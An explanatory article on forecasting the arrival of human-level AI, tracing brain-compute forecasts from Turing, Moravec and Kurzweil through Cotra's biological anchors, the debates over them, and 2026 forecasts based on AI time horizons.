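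Some of the increase may come from better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models an improved version. This matters little to someone who wants to know what work agents can do, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much the models alone have improved.

A score of 100 per cent would be well above parity. If two equally good freelancers did the same project and the evaluators never called a tie, each would win about half the time. An agent as good as the original freelancers would therefore score around 50 per cent, or more if there were many ties. By that standard, a score of 15.8 per cent is nearly a third of the way to parity. However, the score doesn't measure how bad the losing results are, and a freelancer's losing work is probably still usable more often than an agent's.

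The index also counts a nearly finished project as a failure, although a client might pay someone to finish it. On the other hand, the projects are self-contained, while much of a freelancer's work is finding out what the client wants and revising the result when the client changes their mind.

### Whether one threshold makes sense

The main objection to a single threshold for human-level AI is that AI abilities are uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is a week in one kind of work and ten minutes in another, an average of the two describes neither. By the time a system reaches human level in its weakest ability, it will be far beyond people in its strongest, as calculators have always been in arithmetic. On this view, machines and people will never be equal in every ability at once, so it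 makes more sense to track each ability separately.

Others answer that a threshold for human parity can be defined even if a system's abilities are uneven. They propose a system that can do any remote job, meaning any job a person can do entirely through a computer. This definition specifies the tasks and tools, compares the system with the people employers now hire, and asks whether an employer would be as satisfied with the system at the same price. Some remote jobs need both mathematics and tact, so a system that is superhuman at one and hopeless at the other does not qualify. The threshold explicitly excludes jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

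Planned Obsolescence applies a similar idea to one kind of employer. The forecaster defines parity as the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing all its technical staff than giving up its AI agents. An earlier definition put parity at the point where firing them all would slow the company by 25 per cent or less. The forecaster expects the company to reach both points at about the same time, but it might not. A company that would lose 60 per cent of its speed without its staff and 70 per cent without its agents meets the current definition but is far from meeting the earlier one. The current definition compares two losses, and both can be large when people and machines depend on each other.

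The remote-job threshold is more demanding than either, and it is clear enough to help someone who wants to know when employers could do without people. It is less useful as a measure of intelligence, because the last few jobs could delay it for years after machines had taken over most of the work. A threshold of "any" remote job may therefore be reached much later than one of "nearly any."

Jobs also change as machines improve. When software takes over part of a job, the person does the rest and checks the software, so remote jobs increasingly consist of what machines do badly. A fixed threshold therefore requires a fixed list of jobs, defined as people did them in, for example, 2025. By the time a machine can do everything on that list, few people may still be working that way.

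## Predicting the date of human parity from brain estimates

Forecasters who turn a brain-compute estimate into a date for human parity mostly reason the same way. They estimate that the brain performs N operations a second and assume that a machine that performs as many could do what a brain does. They also assume that the price of computing falls at a steady rate, and calculate when N operations a second will become affordable. If the software is ready by then, they expect machines to match people in that year.

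Suppose matching the human brain takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, an affordable computer performs 10¹¹ today, and the speed that a fixed sum of money buys doubles every 18 months. Computers must become 1,000 times faster, which takes ten doublings, or 15 years. If matching the brain really takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, parity comes only five years later, so a rough estimate of the brain is enough for a forecast. An error in the doubling time can change the date more. If speed doubles every three years instead, the original gap takes 30 years to close.

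### Turing's billion bits

Alan Turing based his forecast on memory, not speed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage to do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected the average interrogator to have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

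Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower ones and thought people used only a small part of that capacity for the higher kinds of thinking. He thought the main difficulty was the software. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could fill 10⁹ bits in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought a faster method was desirable, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

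A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary new personal computer in 2000. The hardware was available on time, but no program of that year came close to Turing's standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games in which interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so Turing's date was about 25 years early. GPT-4.5 had learned from examples, much as he suggested, but it needed far more than 125 megabytes.

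### Moravec's supercomputers and $1,000 machines

Hans Moravec revised his dates for a quarter of a century and listed most of the changes in 2004. In 1974, when he put N at 10¹², he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. Nobody started such a project, and by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about 20 years. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he raised N to 10¹³ and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010 and $10,000 machines by 2020 or 2030.

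Supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations a second earlier than predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates this to 2008, but Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several had already exceeded that speed, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Human-level AI had still not arrived by 2010. Robotics researchers could not get time on these machines, so it is hard to say whether the hardware was too slow or the programmers knew too little.

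In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) drew on thirty years of robot vision to argue that software would keep up with hardware. A computer running at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) could track a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow complicated grey patches, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs improved whenever researchers got faster machines, and at higher speeds the programs that learned from examples beat those written by hand. This is decent evidence about vision, but Moravec extended it from the 100 MIPS of the road-following robots to 100 million MIPS, his new estimate for the whole brain, and so to abilities that no robot had begun to show.

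Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and it played about as well as Kasparov. These figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But if Kasparov could apply only a thousandth, the same reasoning gives 3 billion MIPS for the brain. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

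For the 1998 forecast he also changed the price of the machine, asking when N would cost about $1,000. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when human labor is so cheap. He noted that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and concluded that N would reach that price in the 2020s.

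Moravec was right about processing speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the low precision that AI programs use. That is about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000, twice his target. He was also right to dismiss articles from 1996 predicting that chip progress would end in about ten years, having read similar warnings in the 1970s. But the card has only 24,000 megabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million he thought necessary.

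Moravec's predicted date for human-level AI was never quite the same as his date for the hardware. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040.

### Kurzweil's price curve

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* reports that Ray Kurzweil, in about 2001, put N at 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. He expected a $1,000 computer to have ten billion times the power of a brain in 2049. That increase is about 33 doublings in 26 years, or roughly one every nine months.

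The 2023 point on this curve was too high by a factor of 100, since the RTX 4090, on sale that year, gave only 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000. On Kurzweil's curve a factor of 100 is a delay of five years, but prices have fallen much more slowly than the curve assumes. If they halve every two and a half years, a rate that later forecasters took from the recent trend, $1,000 will buy his N in about 2039. Moravec also extrapolated a fast pace, but his date held up because his N was 200 times smaller.

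Kurzweil put human-level AI itself in the late 2020s, and that date may still be about right. In 2023 about 60 of these cards would have supplied 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for just under $100,000, which a company would happily pay for a machine that did the work of several people. Employers therefore do not need the machine to cost $1,000, and if parity does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil's price curve will be only a small part of the reason.

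### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the cost of a computer that could run a human-level system but left out the far greater computation needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her central estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, was the one Carlsmith had favoured. TAI is transformative AI, which Epoch AI explains as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It differs from human parity because it also depends on how people use the machines.

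Cotra asked how many FLOPs it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She took six possible answers from biology and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training cost (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain's speed; examples about half a minute long | 10³¹ | 20% |
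| Genome | Brain's speed; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain's speed; examples about nine hours long | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain's speed; examples about a year long | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

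The three network anchors carry most of the weight. Each uses the same calculation:

training FLOPs = FLOP/s of the model × length of one example in seconds × number of examples.

The horizon is the length of one example, meaning how much experience the model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped. Someone can judge a customer-service reply within seconds, but may need months to judge how well a model learns a new profession. Cotra assumed the model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. She inferred about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters from the usual proportions of neural networks. If the model needs roughly one example per parameter and each lasts a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁸ FLOPs, which matches her median for the long horizon.

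Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called the choice of horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, although both use the same estimate of the brain's computing power. A model can do a lot of useful work without training on year-long examples, and the skills it learns on short ones may carry over to longer tasks. But natural selection acted on people over generations, so the ability to learn a profession may require training on long examples.

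Cotra calculated the evolution anchor with a simpler multiplication. Most animals that have ever lived were tiny, so she used the nematode worm as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ worms at 10⁴ FLOP/s each perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. She thought people could improve on evolution in obvious ways, such as by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability.

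The genome anchor has a different weakness. It assumes that people can describe a brain in 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The mouse genome is about as large. Cotra calculated that if researchers could exploit such a compact description, they could spend about $2 million to train a mouse-like model that learns new video games, but nobody had done so by 2020.

### A lifetime of computation

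Of the six, the lifetime anchor is the easiest to test, because training runs have already passed the figure behind it. Cotra multiplied the brain's speed by the time a person takes to reach full productivity, about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

In 2022 Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or two and a half times the estimated computation of a human brain over a lifetime. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 100 lifetimes. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to 940 lifetimes. All of these models fall short of people in some kinds of work, so with present methods a brain's lifetime of computation has not been enough to produce general parity.

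Cotra expected this. She noted that models already needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, although its training used only about 10²³ FLOPs, a tenth of a lifetime's computation. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like. She therefore raised the lifetime figure about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOPs, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

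She raised it again, to 10²⁸, because she reasoned that if transformative AI cost only a little more than the $1 million or so spent on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOPs and reduced the odds of anything up to 10²⁷. The argument now looks weak for the upper part of that range. Companies had not yet tried training runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2020, and when they did, the results were valuable enough to justify paying for larger ones.

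### From a training cost to a date

To get a date, Cotra had to estimate when somebody could afford these training runs. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

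Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that using a different biological quantity would not fix the method. His criticism of Moravec, that the computing power needed depends on what the builders know about minds, applies equally to Cotra. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he adds that forecasters can graph the computing power available each year but can't easily graph the growth of that knowledge.

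He uses the brain's power consumption to illustrate the problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in very different ways, and he argues that they use computation just as differently.

This analogy overlooks an important difference between watts and FLOPs. Researchers had found by 2020 that neural networks improve fairly predictably as their training uses more computation, so a forecaster can extrapolate, but there is no comparable rule for watts. However, this regularity doesn't identify the point at which a network matches a person. Cotra had to use the brain to estimate that point, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to this step.

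Yudkowsky is more persuasive about algorithmic progress. Cotra treated new knowledge as reducing the computation needed for a task. He points out that if this were right, researchers with the methods of 2006 could have matched any achievement of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. In 2006 they were only beginning to find out how to train networks with many layers. An average rate of improvement is a poor description of advances that make possible things nobody could previously do with any realistic amount of computation.

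Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky attacks a claim Cotra never made. On Karnofsky's reading, she argued that once people could afford to build transformative AI by training an enormous version of a 2020 network, somebody would probably have done so or found something cheaper. She did not assume that they would use this crude method. Her date is therefore a soft upper bound, which new ideas can only bring forward. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes the report as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

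The bound holds only if the crude method would eventually work, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected in 2021 that a scaled-up GPT with the training methods of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed that level, but their developers also added new kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering, so his exact prediction remains untested. Karnofsky's broader expectation that the successful methods would be descendants of the existing ones has held up better.

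An upper bound is also less useful than a forecast. If parity arrives in 2030, a bound of 2052 will have been correct, but anyone who planned around it will be 22 years late. Karnofsky did not present the bound as a complete forecast, though Cotra considered her median a rough central estimate after allowing for the obstacles that her calculation left out.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always expect human-level AI thirty years from now. Cotra's 2020 forecast of about 2050 fits the rule. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts follow it only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been a sensible answer for most of that time. The match with Platt's law would count against Cotra's forecast only if parity were still as far away as ever, which few forecasters now believe.

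### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics disputed, but had badly underestimated one rate. He relied on a 2025 evaluation by John Crox, who compared measurements by Epoch AI with her assumptions and those of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on them.

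The relevant quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress tripled efficiency each year, when they had expected a yearly gain of about 1.3-fold.

The forecasters' total was therefore too low by a factor of about three a year. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.3, or roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from the length of training runs, which the forecasters ignored. They were close on the price of computation and on companies' willingness to spend.

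Small yearly differences add up over a gap as large as Cotra's. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOPs in 2020, and her most likely anchor requires almost 10³⁵, so the gap is about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to close it is

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Starting from 2020, the slower rate gives 2042 and the faster one 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take 31 years. Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030.

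A similar calculation shows that the brain estimate was not the main problem. In Cotra's network anchors, a tenfold error in the model's computation per second becomes roughly a hundredfold error in training computation, because a model that does more computation per second usually has more parameters and so needs more examples. Correcting this error would move the date by about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Alexander adds that dropping every anchor except the network anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

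Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like matching AlexNet but not at transformative AI.

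Both steps made the estimate too low. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, so even the study's own figure is well below threefold. Alexander explains that researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while the hardest tasks still left a lot of room for improvement. He credits the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing at the time that this part of the forecast had little support. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety company Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra should have used a range for such rates instead of single values. With a range, she would probably have given early dates more than a 10 per cent chance.

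Even after six years, the rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the usual estimate of threefold per year with figures of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures measure how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing level of ability. They depend heavily on which models are included, because a model that used computation inefficiently, such as Grok 3, is easy to match with less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, gives about sixfold per year.

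The choice of rate affects how far the field has moved along Cotra's scale. Her figures assume 2020 methods, so the compute of a newer training run has to be converted. At threefold a year, six years of progress make each FLOP equivalent to 729 FLOPs in 2020, and GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs become about 7 × 10²⁹. That exceeds the lifetime median but is a fifteenth of the short-horizon median. At sixfold a year, they become 4 × 10³¹, which exceeds both.

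Cotra's date of 2052 could still prove correct, since it is a quarter of a century away. Alexander can use Epoch's measurements to show that she was wrong about the growth of effective compute, but when he calls her median about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with other people's forecasts. Cotra was also forecasting a revolution in the whole economy, which may take much longer than a system that can do most remote jobs.

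### How much credit computing power deserves

If human parity were to arrive around 2030, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would have been only 10 to 20 years too early. Karnofsky already found the forecast impressive in 2021, when his own median was about 2060. Moravec made it decades ahead, when nobody knew how to build the technology and most people thought it was far off.

This is a fair defence, with two qualifications. Between 1974 and 1999, Moravec named about five dates, ranging from the mid-1980s to 2040, so one was likely to be close. A forecast can also come true for the wrong reasons. He expected cheap computers to make human-level machines worthwhile, but companies reached today's systems by spending enormous sums on training. However, his plan to train on large computers and copy the results into small ones is much like what the industry does now.

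His central claim, that progress in AI depends mainly on computing power, has held up better than his critics in the 1970s expected. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute and the length of tasks that AI can do both grew three- to fourfold a year for a long time. Alexander gives Cotra similar credit for seeing in 2020 that larger training runs would keep producing better AI.

Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster, although the growth of computation has not sped up. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of recent progress to better algorithms, and Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who insisted that knowledge mattered as much as hardware. But algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computing power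 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What forecasters use in 2026

Some forecasts still use brain estimates. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, took the amount of training needed from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI on AI research. But the most discussed forecasts now start from what AI systems can already do, especially their time horizons, and estimate when AI will take over the work of AI developers.

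In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimates that if progress continued at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rapid phase, in which AI speeds up its own development, would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computation and staff. Two of the group's forecasters gave medians of 2029 and the early 2030s for the full automation of coding, a narrower milestone than human parity. They expect superintelligence to follow within a year or two.

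These forecasts have a weakness much like the old N, because they depend on a judgment of how long a time horizon AI needs before it can seriously accelerate its own development. Alexander reports that the group guessed between a few weeks and a few months. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold error in this threshold moves the forecast date by only a year. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months, as it was from 2019 to 2025, the same error moves it by almost two years.
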